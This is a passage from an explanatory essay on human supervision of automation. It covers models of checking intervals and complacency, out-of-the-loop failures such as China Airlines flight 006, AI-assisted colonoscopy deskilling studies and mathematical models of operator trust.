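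Real recruiters can't reach certainty by trying harder, as Collins's figure of 72.3 per cent without AI shows. Dell'Acqua accepts that assuming they can is a simplification. He argues that the same tension would remain if effort improved accuracy without bringing certainty, although a perfect machine would then do better than a useless one.

### How often should an operator check?

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed faults. An operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them all the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults. To show complacency, researchers need to work out how often the operator should have checked and show that they checked less often.

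A simple model can supply such a standard. Suppose that an operator checks a machine every *T* minutes. Each check costs *c*, in effort or in time lost from other work, so checking costs *c*/*T* per minute. Faults arise at a rate of λ per minute, and each one does harm of *h* for every minute it goes unnoticed. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so it waits *T*/2 minutes on average before the operator finds it. Unnoticed faults therefore cost λ*hT*/2 per minute, and the total cost per minute is:

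*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its rate of change with *T*, −*c*/*T*² + λ*h*/2, is zero. That gives the best interval between checks:

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*)

The table below shows the results for three fault rates, using the invented values *c* = 1 and *h* = 2. The last column shows how many faults an experimenter would count as caught if the operator had to notice them within five minutes.

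| Faults per minute (λ) | Best interval between checks | Average delay in noticing a fault | Faults noticed within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% |
| 0.001 | 32 minutes | 16 minutes | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 5% |

When faults become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks grows from 10 to 100 minutes, and the average fault goes unnoticed for 50 minutes instead of five. So even a perfectly calibrated operator notices rarer faults later. In an experiment that allowed five minutes to detect each fault, this operator would miss 95 per cent of the rarer faults and look complacent.

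Greater reliability still benefits the system as a whole. In 10,000 minutes, the least reliable machine has 100 faults, which go unnoticed for a total of 500 minutes. The most reliable one has a single fault, which goes unnoticed for 50 minutes. But that fault does 10 times as much harm as any of the 100, and the operator who has to deal with it hasn't looked at the machine for some time.

The model also gives a way to identify real complacency. At the lowest fault rate, an operator who checks every 200 minutes is complacent and one who checks every 50 minutes is too suspicious. Either way, the total loss from checks and missed faults is 25 per cent higher than necessary. Researchers would need to record when people check as well as which faults they miss, and roughly estimate the loss from each check and each missed fault.

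The model can also explain the effect of other work in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. For someone with nothing else to do, a check takes almost no time from other work, so the best interval between checks is close to zero whatever the reliability. Adding two tasks raises *c*, because each check then takes time from them. Shifting attention to other work can therefore be part of a sensible response to rare faults. The model explains the difference between steady and changing reliability less well, because it assumes a constant fault rate.

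It also assumes that faults are rare enough that two seldom arise between checks, that every check reveals any fault present, and that no alarm goes off between checks. The operator must also know λ, *c* and *h*. If faults become 100 times rarer but 100 times more harmful per minute, the best interval doesn't change. A low fault rate therefore doesn't justify inattention where a failure could kill people.

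The assumption that harm builds up steadily matters most in an aircraft, where a fault may do nothing for a while and then cause a disaster. Suppose instead that a fault is harmless if the operator notices it within five minutes and otherwise is as bad as making 1,000 checks. At one fault per 100 minutes, the operator should check every five minutes. At one fault per 10,000 minutes, the operator should never check, because checking every five minutes means 0.2 checks per minute, while never checking causes an average loss equivalent to only 0.1 checks per minute, and no interval in between does better. Checking every five minutes becomes the best policy again if the disaster is worse than making 2,000 checks, as a plane crash surely would be. By this standard, a pilot who stops checking such a machine is complacent even though it almost never fails.

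Real operators also have to learn the fault rate as they go. Suppose an operator starts by expecting one fault every 10 minutes and gives that guess as much weight as 10 minutes of experience. After 20 minutes without a fault, the estimate falls to one every 30 minutes, and the best interval between checks grows by about 70 per cent. This kind of learning, rather than a loss of vigilance, could explain some of the decline that Molloy and Parasuraman found late in their sessions.

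But operators can learn only from the faults they notice. An operator who notices one fault in three, and counts only those, will estimate the fault rate at a third of its true value and wait about 70 per cent too long between checks. If the evidence of a fault disappears before the next check, the operator will miss more faults as the gaps grow, and the estimate will fall further. Sibley and colleagues may have observed the start of this process. In their study, participants who failed to notice the automation's mistakes trusted it more afterwards.

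## What happens when the automation fails without warning

An operator who rarely checks a reliable machine still has to notice when it fails, understand the fault, choose an action and carry it out. An alarm helps with the first step, but if the automation fails silently, all four are left to someone who may not have touched the machine for hours.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe operators whose vigilance has dropped and who struggle to understand the system or take back manual control when it behaves unexpectedly. According to *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, this out-of-the-loop problem is still hard to quantify after decades of research. One reason may be that the term covers several difficulties. For example, two operators might both take control a minute late, one because she didn't see the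 fault and the other because he saw it but misread it.

### Four steps against the clock

People who control a process by hand notice many faults because the machine stops responding to them. Supervisors have to find the fault on a display, which may be wrong. *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident on the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017. A computer restarted overnight and lost the line's temporary speed limits. The signallers' screen held old data and still showed the limits as loaded, so watching it would not have revealed the fault. A train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30.

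By the time an operator notices that automation has failed, it may be too late to prevent an accident. In 2009, the Washington Metro's train control system failed to detect a stopped train, so the train behind it did not brake automatically. The second train's operator applied the emergency brake on seeing the stopped train but could not stop in time, and nine people died.

To understand a fault, an operator needs to know what the process was doing before it. Bainbridge's manual controllers kept track of this as they worked, but a supervisor may have to work it out while the fault is getting worse. For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, who each described one occasion when they had stepped in on their own initiative and one when the system had prompted them to. Diagnosis took up a larger share of their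 accounts of the prompted interventions. This makes sense, because a pilot usually has a reason for stepping in unprompted but has to look for one after an alarm. The interviews covered only incidents that ended well, so they can't show how often diagnosis fails.

Choosing an action also takes knowledge of what the automation can and cannot do, and carrying it out takes practised skill. A peripheral operator may be short of both. The four steps together have to fit into the time *T* between the start of the fault and the harm:

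*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(choose) + *t*(act) < *T*

The table gives invented times, in seconds, for three operators facing the same fault.

| | Notice | Understand | Choose | Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In manual control | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Peripheral, no alarm | 30 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 80 |
| Peripheral, with alarm | 5 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 55 |

If *T* is 60 seconds, the operator in manual control has 30 seconds to spare, and the peripheral operator succeeds only with an alarm. If *T* is 45 seconds, the peripheral operator fails even with an alarm, because they are slower at every step after it. Real operators can overlap the steps, for instance by braking before they know what is wrong, but this works only when some action is safe regardless of the fault.

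### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was nearly ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles, cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet. Billings cites the accident that followed as a case of operators who were too remote from the machine's operation. This account follows the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

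In light turbulence, the automation reduced power on all four engines and then restored it, but engine 4, the outermost on the right wing, did not recover. Uneven thrust makes an aircraft swing and roll towards the dead engine, and pilots normally counter this with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it could only hold the wings level by turning the control wheel left, up to about 23 degrees.

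| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Engines 1 to 3 begin to regain power, but engine 4 lags. The autopilot starts turning the wheel left. | The flight engineer tries engine 4's throttle. |
| 10:12:42 | Engine 4 flames out and the aircraft begins to slow down. | The captain then orders a restart. |
| 10:13:43 | The wheel reaches the autopilot's limit. | The captain is watching the airspeed fall. |
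| 10:13:58 | The aircraft rolls through wings-level and starts to bank right. | |
| 10:14:11 | | The first officer asks air traffic control for a lower altitude. |
| About 10:14:30 | The bank passes 20 degrees. | The captain releases the altitude hold and uses the autopilot to lower the nose. |
| 10:14:50 | The bank is 64 degrees. | The captain disconnects the autopilot. |
| 10:15:23 | The aircraft has fallen 10,000 feet in 33 seconds and rolled through almost a full circle. | Both pilots think their attitude indicators have failed. |
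| 10:17:13 | The aircraft is fairly stable at 9,577 feet. | The captain has regained control after seeing the horizon below the clouds. |

The crew landed at San Francisco with large parts of the horizontal tail missing. Two people had serious injuries.

The captain knew about the engine problem almost at once, but he missed that the autopilot was running out of ways to compensate for it. The NTSB says he stayed outside the "control loop" for three minutes and 40 seconds. For most of that time, his usual instruments gave him little reason to worry about anything except speed. By 10:14 the heading had changed by only about four degrees, and the attitude indicator, which displays bank and pitch, showed the wings level or tilted slightly to the left.

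The clearest sign of trouble was the control wheel in front of the pilot, which was turning further and further left. Pilots don't normally include the wheel in their scan of the instruments, and his hands weren't on it. If he had been flying manually, he would have had to make those movements himself, and the NTSB thinks he would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of hidden fault two years earlier. When the attitude indicator began to show a steep bank, he was looking at the airspeed indicator next to it.

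When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was already well over on its side, and he had seconds to understand what was happening. He and the first officer saw the horizon line spin on their attitude indicators and concluded that the instruments were broken, but the NTSB found no evidence of this. The flight engineer thought the other three engines had failed too, but they were at or near idle.

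The captain had also made poor choices earlier. His training manual told him to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disconnect the autopilot, but he did neither when the engine first lagged. He ordered a restart at 41,000 feet, although the engine could not be expected to restart above 30,000. When he finally took the controls, he turned the wheel up to 59 degrees to the right while the plane was rolling right, and the NTSB believes he probably made matters worse. The airline's simulator training did not include recovery from unusual attitudes, and training at the major US airlines was similar.

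The NTSB identified the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It was 2:14 a.m. in Taipei, hours after he normally went to sleep. The NTSB rejected fatigue as an explanation because he had been alert to the engine problem and the speed. That reasoning isn't conclusive, since a tired pilot might well fixate on one instrument and neglect the rest.

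The same engine on the same aircraft had lost power at high altitude on two other flights in the preceding days. Those crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued to their destinations. An autopilot and a failed engine were therefore not enough to cause a disaster, even if they made it possible for this captain to overlook one developing.

### Looking at the danger without acting

An operator can look at a problem and still not respond to it, so making operators look in the right place, as Flight 006 might suggest, may not be enough. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how people's situation awareness changes when a machine makes their decisions. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to reach a decision, and varied how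 much control people kept.

When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness made slower decisions. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought automation most likely reduced awareness by shifting people from active to passive processing. A navigator who has to choose a route must compare the options and remember why one is better, while a navigator who is given a route can read the same information without doing either. If they are right, checking more often would not fully restore the awareness lost to automation.

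In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues studied a similar problem in cars, using three test-track experiments. Across the experiments, 106 drivers supervised automation that drove very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the drivers had to intervene.

Victor and colleagues used reminders that kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and told drivers explicitly about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed into a bag or a stationary car while looking at it. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in expectations, because the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act. Some of those who hit the bag may have thought it harmless, but that would not explain the crashes into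 the stationary car.

The 28 per cent figure alone doesn't show how many people would have crashed if they had been driving manually. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment that compared manual driving with Level 2 driving, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise it. When a hazard developed, drivers using the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers had acted before the hazard forced them to.

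The researchers found a difference in how soon people first looked at only one type of pedestrian hazard, and they warn that it may be due to chance. The delay therefore seems to have come mostly between looking and acting. Drivers may have spent part of it waiting, reasonably, to see whether the car would brake by itself. Waiting does no harm when the car brakes, as a reliable system nearly always does, so drivers have little opportunity to learn that it is dangerous.

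### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people lose awareness when they hand over decisions, designers could leave more decisions to them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) notes that designers had traditionally given each task entirely to the human or entirely to the machine, and explores intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. The drawback is that the machine then does less of the work even when it would have done it well.

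In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* (2021), Wickens argues that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes people respond worse when it fails. He compares this trade-off to felling trees: "the higher the tree, the harder it falls." His main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which he published with Onnasch, Li and Manzey. It found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse.

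Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that a low degree of automation costs an operator 5 units of time and minor errors on a normal flight and 200 on a flight when it fails. A high degree costs 3 units normally and 1,000 at a failure. (All four numbers are invented.) If the automation fails on a share *p* of flights, the high degree is cheaper on average when

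3(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p* < 5(1 − *p*) + 200*p*

This is true when *p* is below about one in 400. At one failure in 1,000 flights, the high degree costs an average of 4.0 units per flight and the low degree 5.2. But the calculation assumes that the cost of a failure is fixed. If operators got so out of practice that a failure under the high degree cost more than about 2,200 units, the low degree would have the lower average cost at this failure rate. Averages may also be the wrong standard if the failures kill people.

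In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the meta-analysis applies to complex workplaces at all. Only four of its 18 experiments included participants who weren't students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. They compare these four with their own experiment, which tested four levels of automated procedures with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator.

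As in the meta-analysis, they ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means results rose consistently with automation, −1 means they fell consistently, and 0 means there was no relationship.

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
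| Military personnel outside their expertise | −0.82 | no value | 0 |
| Military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | no value | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | no value | no value |
| Nuclear operators | 0 | no value | 1 |

These results don't fit the meta-analysis well. Only the pilots did better at routine work with more automation. The nuclear operators' situation awareness improved as automation increased, and the effect was large (a partial eta-squared of 0.30, meaning automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation left after removing the experiment's other effects). Perhaps automated procedures freed the operators to look at the whole plant, much as the autopilot in Bainbridge's example freed pilots to think during an emergency.

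The table has much less information about failures. It gives performance after a failure only for the experiment with air traffic controllers, which found no relationship. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that evidence for the trade-off in experts is lacking, but one null result can't show that experts are immune to it.

The zeros are also hard to interpret. The method gives two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them is statistically significant, so a small experiment can easily produce a 0 even when automation has a real effect. Small experiments are more likely with professionals, who are harder to recruit than students. The method can also exaggerate effects, because one significant difference between two conditions is enough for a perfect 1. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about whether it supports conclusions about the effects of automation.

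Their deeper objection is that real automation doesn't form a single scale. They quote a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had started with fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in different combinations. On flight 006, the automation controlled the aircraft's height, heading and speed, which would put it high on most scales, but it could not control the rudder. Knowing about that limit might have saved the captain from the dive, but knowing the automation's level would not have helped him.

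In 2021, Wickens still defended the trade-off and advised designers to resist very high degrees of automation in safety-critical systems, citing accident reports as well as the meta-analysis. Accident reports do involve experts, but they leave out the failures that experts handled well, such as the two earlier losses of power on the China Airlines aircraft. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to give professionals different degrees of automation in a realistic simulator, make the automation fail without warning, and measure how well they recovered.

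### Do unused skills fade?

An operator who notices a fault and understands it may still lack the skill to deal with it. Bainbridge expected skills to fade without use, but a poor takeover doesn't prove that they have faded, because the operator may never have had the skill. The captain of flight 006 had flown for 15,494 hours, including 3,748 on the Boeing 747, but had experienced engine failures only in a simulator. To detect fading, researchers have to measure how well the same people perform without automation before and after a period of using it.

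Two such tests come from colonoscopy, in which doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for growths. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, either in the three months before their centres introduced it or in the three months after.

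Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in unassisted colonoscopies was 22.4 per cent. The drop of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But Budzyń and colleagues used existing records and did not assign patients at random. According to the review, the drop could have come from the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the mix of patients. The mix matters especially because the centres were using AI for some patients by then. If doctors tended to use AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, they would find fewer adenomas in the other patients without having lost any skill.

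*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that was planned in advance. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

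| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before the AI arrived. The less experienced doctors' remaining apparent gain, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, almost vanished when the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. The doctors in this group who had found polyps most often before the AI arrived did a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

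This trial is better evidence than the Polish study because it followed a plan and removed the AI for everyone, so doctors could not choose which patients to examine without it. But it doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI phase were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89, so the intervals overlap, although the studies counted different growths. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes their results unreliable.

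Both results may be right if deskilling depends on how much a person relies on the machine. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have kept searching much as before. In both countries, the doctors still handled the instrument and looked at the screen themselves, so they were far more involved than a pilot whose autopilot flies for ten hours.

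## How trust grows and how a failure reduces it

After a failure, the operator has to decide whether to give the task back to the machine. That decision depends partly on trust, so researchers have tracked how operators' trust changes as a machine works, fails and works again. Most of these experiments use simulated plants or short computer tasks, where faults have no serious consequences.

### Ratings and behaviour

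Researchers usually ask operators to rate their trust with a number or a position on a slider. Some instead infer trust from reliance, such as how often people accept the machine's advice. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that ratings and reliance usually rise and fall together, but that the strength of the link varies widely.

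In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) wanted a machine that could adapt to its user's trust from moment to moment. They could not keep interrupting people to ask for ratings, so they estimated trust from compliance, meaning agreement with the machine's recommendation. Participants searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen, after a robot had surveyed each one. A search in heavy armour was safe and took about seven seconds, while a search in light armour took three seconds, plus another 20 for an injury if the participant met gunmen.

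With these numbers, compliance can be a poor guide to trust. Suppose that a participant cares only about time and thinks the robot's report has a probability *q* of being right. If the robot reports no gunmen, light armour takes 3 + 20(1 − *q*) seconds on average, which is less than the seven seconds for heavy armour when *q* is above 0.8. If the robot reports gunmen, light armour takes 3 + 20*q* seconds on average, so heavy armour is the better choice when *q* is above 0.2. A participant who thinks the robot is right half the time should therefore wear heavy armour whatever it reports. An experimenter who saw only the trials in which the robot warned of gunmen would see this person comply every time and conclude that they trusted the robot completely.

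Ratings can also disagree with each other. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants rated their trust on a slider after every trial and filled in two standard questionnaires at the end. The averages were:

| Aid's reliability | Slider after the last trial | First questionnaire | Second questionnaire |
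|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

Most of the difference in trust lies between 70 and 80 per cent reliability on the slider, but between 80 and 90 per cent on the questionnaires. Each group answered all three measures within a short time, so differences between the groups' members can't explain this mismatch. The wording may explain some of it. On the slider, people rated only how much they trusted the aid. The first questionnaire also included questions about whether the aid is deceptive and has integrity, which are odd things to ask about a program that picks the left or right picture.

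### The pasteurisation-plant experiments

Many of the classic findings come from simulated pasteurisation plants, in which participants run pumps and a heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Muir and Moray reported two such experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Participants based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

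Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. This makes sense if operators care about whether they can work around a fault. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 20 per cent too little by setting it 25 per cent higher, but no setting will correct a pump that is sometimes 5 per cent high and sometimes 5 per cent low.

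Muir and Moray also found that when one function of a component failed, operators trusted its other function less, but they did not lose trust in an independent component of the same plant. Operators used the automation they trusted and monitored it less, and they ran the plant by hand where they distrusted the automation. A loss of trust can therefore be useful, because it makes operators monitor the machine again.

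It is unclear how well these results hold up. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Lee and others in 2021, and records it as failed. Operators in that experiment used automatic control more than manual control, unlike operators in the original experiments. This difference is a reason not to rely heavily on any one result from the 1996 experiments, though it doesn't show that faults leave trust intact.

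John Lee and Neville Moray had earlier used a similar plant to study how trust changes over time. Yang and colleagues report that participants in the 1992 experiment completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

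Lee and Moray expressed this pattern in an equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set out as follows:

*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁*P*(*t*) + *A*₁φ₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *A*₂*F*(*t*) + *A*₂φ₃*F*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

Here *T*(*t*) is trust on trial *t*, *P* is the plant's performance (its output divided by its input), and *F* indicates whether a fault occurred. *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the weights of performance and faults. The three φ terms determine how much the previous trial affects the current one, and *a*(*t*) is random variation. Trust on each trial therefore depends on trust on the previous trial, and on the plant's performance and any faults on the current and previous trials.

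The first term makes trust slow to change. Suppose an operator's trust has settled at 8 out of 10, performance stays constant, and φ₁ is 0.7, *A*₂ is −1 and φ₃ is 0.2 (all invented values). The table compares a fault that lasts one trial with a permanent one.

| Trial | Trust after a one-trial fault | Trust with a permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
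| 3 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

After the brief fault, trust takes several trials to return, even though the machine works perfectly again. With the permanent fault, trust keeps falling until it levels off at 4. Lee (1992) likewise reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials.

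According to Lee and See, real operators' trust declined under a lasting fault only until they understood the fault and learned to accommodate it. The second column leaves this out. The equation can represent it through the performance terms, because an operator who compensates for a bad pump raises the plant's output. But the machine's rating then rises because of the operator's skill, even though the machine is as faulty as before.

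Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nothing in the model explains why the influences on trust should be additive, and that the model may not apply outside the experiment it came from. A different task would at least need its own definitions of performance and fault.

### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who distrusts a machine may still use it if the alternative is worse. Lee and Moray argued in 1994 that operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the job by hand, and choose the method they rate higher. Lee tested this in the same kind of plant by asking operators to rate both. A model using trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. A second experiment with different faults gave similar results.

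The model's bias term represents a steady leaning towards manual or automatic control, which Lee found to match people's general attitudes to automation. Some of the variation that the model explains may therefore be habit that would have existed regardless of how the pumps performed.

Other experiments support the role of self-confidence. Lee and See describe a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. People can therefore choose badly even when they faithfully follow the comparison between their trust and their self-confidence.

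Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, used the comparison to model how operators switch between the two modes. In the model, an operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. The operator turns the automation on when this preference rises above a threshold θ, turns it off when it falls below −θ, and otherwise stays in the current mode.

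Suppose self-confidence stays at 0.6 and θ is 0.1. An operator whose trust starts at 0.8 leaves the automation on. A fault lowers trust to 0.55, below self-confidence, but the operator still doesn't switch. A second fault lowers it to 0.45, and the operator takes over. When trust climbs back to 0.65, the operator continues by hand, because trust would have to pass 0.7 before the operator switched back. So an operator with trust of 0.65 may be using the machine or avoiding it, depending on what happened earlier. Trust can therefore change a lot before the operator switches in either direction, which is another reason why reliance and ratings diverge.

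Trust can also stop recovering because operators who have switched a machine off can't see that it has improved. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that operators can observe all the time, such as an air traffic controller's radar, from automation they can judge only by using it, such as a photocopier's automatic sorter. In their model, someone who stops using the second kind gets no new evidence about it, and their belief drifts back towards their initial one. Lee and See suggest that this lack of evidence is one reason trust in the pasteurisation plant didn't fully recover when the automation became more reliable.

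### What one success or failure is worth

Lee and Moray's participants saw only two pump faults, too few to show much about what makes one failure worse than another. Yang and colleagues exposed people to many more failures. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each and then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they thought they had seen before. An automated aid then recommended one, and they could change their answer. They learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

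This design records what the person could do alone, what the aid advised and how the trial ended. The table shows the average change in trust for six of the eight combinations; the other two almost never occurred.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
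| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice reduced trust more than good advice increased it. When people were right both times, it took about three correct recommendations to make up for one wrong one. The same asymmetry had appeared in earlier experiments with only one or two failures, including one by Manzey and colleagues in 2012. Here it persisted when the aid failed on up to 12 of the 40 trials.

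Trust also depended on the person's own success. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it rescued someone from a mistake but by only 1.2 when they already had the answer, a statistically significant difference. Bad advice that left the person with a wrong final answer seemed to lower trust more when they had been right at first (5.0 points) than when they had been wrong from the start (4.2 points), but this difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07).

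Bad advice also reduced trust less when it did no harm. Trust fell by 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer because of the aid's advice, and by 3.7 when they kept that answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the advice was equally wrong in both cases. Another possible explanation is that people who kept their answer were surer of it and already suspected that the aid was wrong, so they learned less from the feedback.

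People also judge automation more harshly for failing on easy tasks than on difficult ones, according to 2006 work by Madhavan and others that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite. If a machine fails at something anyone could do, people may infer that it can't be trusted with anything harder. That inference works fairly well for human colleagues, but different tasks may be difficult for a machine. A program could miss an obvious shape in a picture and still be better than any person at detecting faint ones.

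### Railway signallers

Most of these participants had used their machine for an hour or a few days. Railway signallers in Britain have worked for decades with a system that sets routes for trains automatically, using the timetable and rules for deciding which late train goes first. It doesn't show which route it will set next. Signallers can switch it off, but they usually leave it running and step in briefly to set a route themselves or stop it acting on one section of track.

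Researchers sat with experienced signallers at four signalling centres for 90 minutes at a time and recorded whether they were monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing nothing connected with signalling. They also gave the signallers a questionnaire about aspects of trust, such as the system's reliability and how well they understood it.

Signallers behaved quite differently even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. Some aspects of trust differed between those who intervened a lot and those who intervened little, and the difference was clearer for understanding than for reliability or competence. One plausible reason is that the system is so reliable that nobody doubts it will work, so signallers differ instead over whether they can predict what it will do.

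The direction of causation is unclear, since signallers who leave the system alone may learn how it behaves, and those who understand it may feel less need to intervene. But the result is a reason not to treat an intervention as a sign that the system has failed, because signallers may override even a reliable system when they can't predict what it will do.

### A model in which a good record protects trust

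Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple way to calculate trust from a machine's record. The operator keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and trust is the share of the total that is good:

trust = α/(α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, the success weight, to α, and each failure adds a different amount, the failure weight, to β. The model treats trust as uncertain and describes it with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose average is α/(α + β). The starting values of α and β represent what the person expected before using the machine.

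Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' warnings about threats in photographs. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error in predicting a new person's trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly lower than that of earlier models. For most participants, the failure weight was larger than the success weight.

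Showing that people overreact to failures requires evidence that they give failures more weight than successes, not just that trust falls more after a failure than it rises after a success. Suppose both weights are 1 and trust is at 0.75. A success then raises trust only a third as much as a failure lowers it, because there is less room above 0.75 than below. That is close to the ratio in Yang and colleagues' picture test, where trust was mostly well above the middle of the scale. People who kept an accurate average of the aid's record would have shown the same asymmetry.

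Some evidence from the picture test counts against simple averaging. If people simply averaged an aid's record, a failure should lower their trust by about 2.3 times as much as a success raises it when the aid is right 70 per cent of the time, and by nine times as much when it is right 90 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes in trust, although 75 people divided among three levels of reliability may be too few to detect one.

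Suppose an operator starts with α = 1 and β = 1, so trust is 0.5. Let the success weight be 1 and the failure weight 10, both invented for this example. After five successes, α is 6 and trust is 6/7, or 0.86. One failure then raises β to 11, and trust falls to 6/17, or 0.35. If the failure instead comes after 50 successes, α is 51 and trust falls from 51/52, or 0.98, to 51/62, or 0.82.

| Successes before the failure | Trust before | Trust after | Further successes needed to regain the earlier level |
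|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 60 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 510 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 5,010 |

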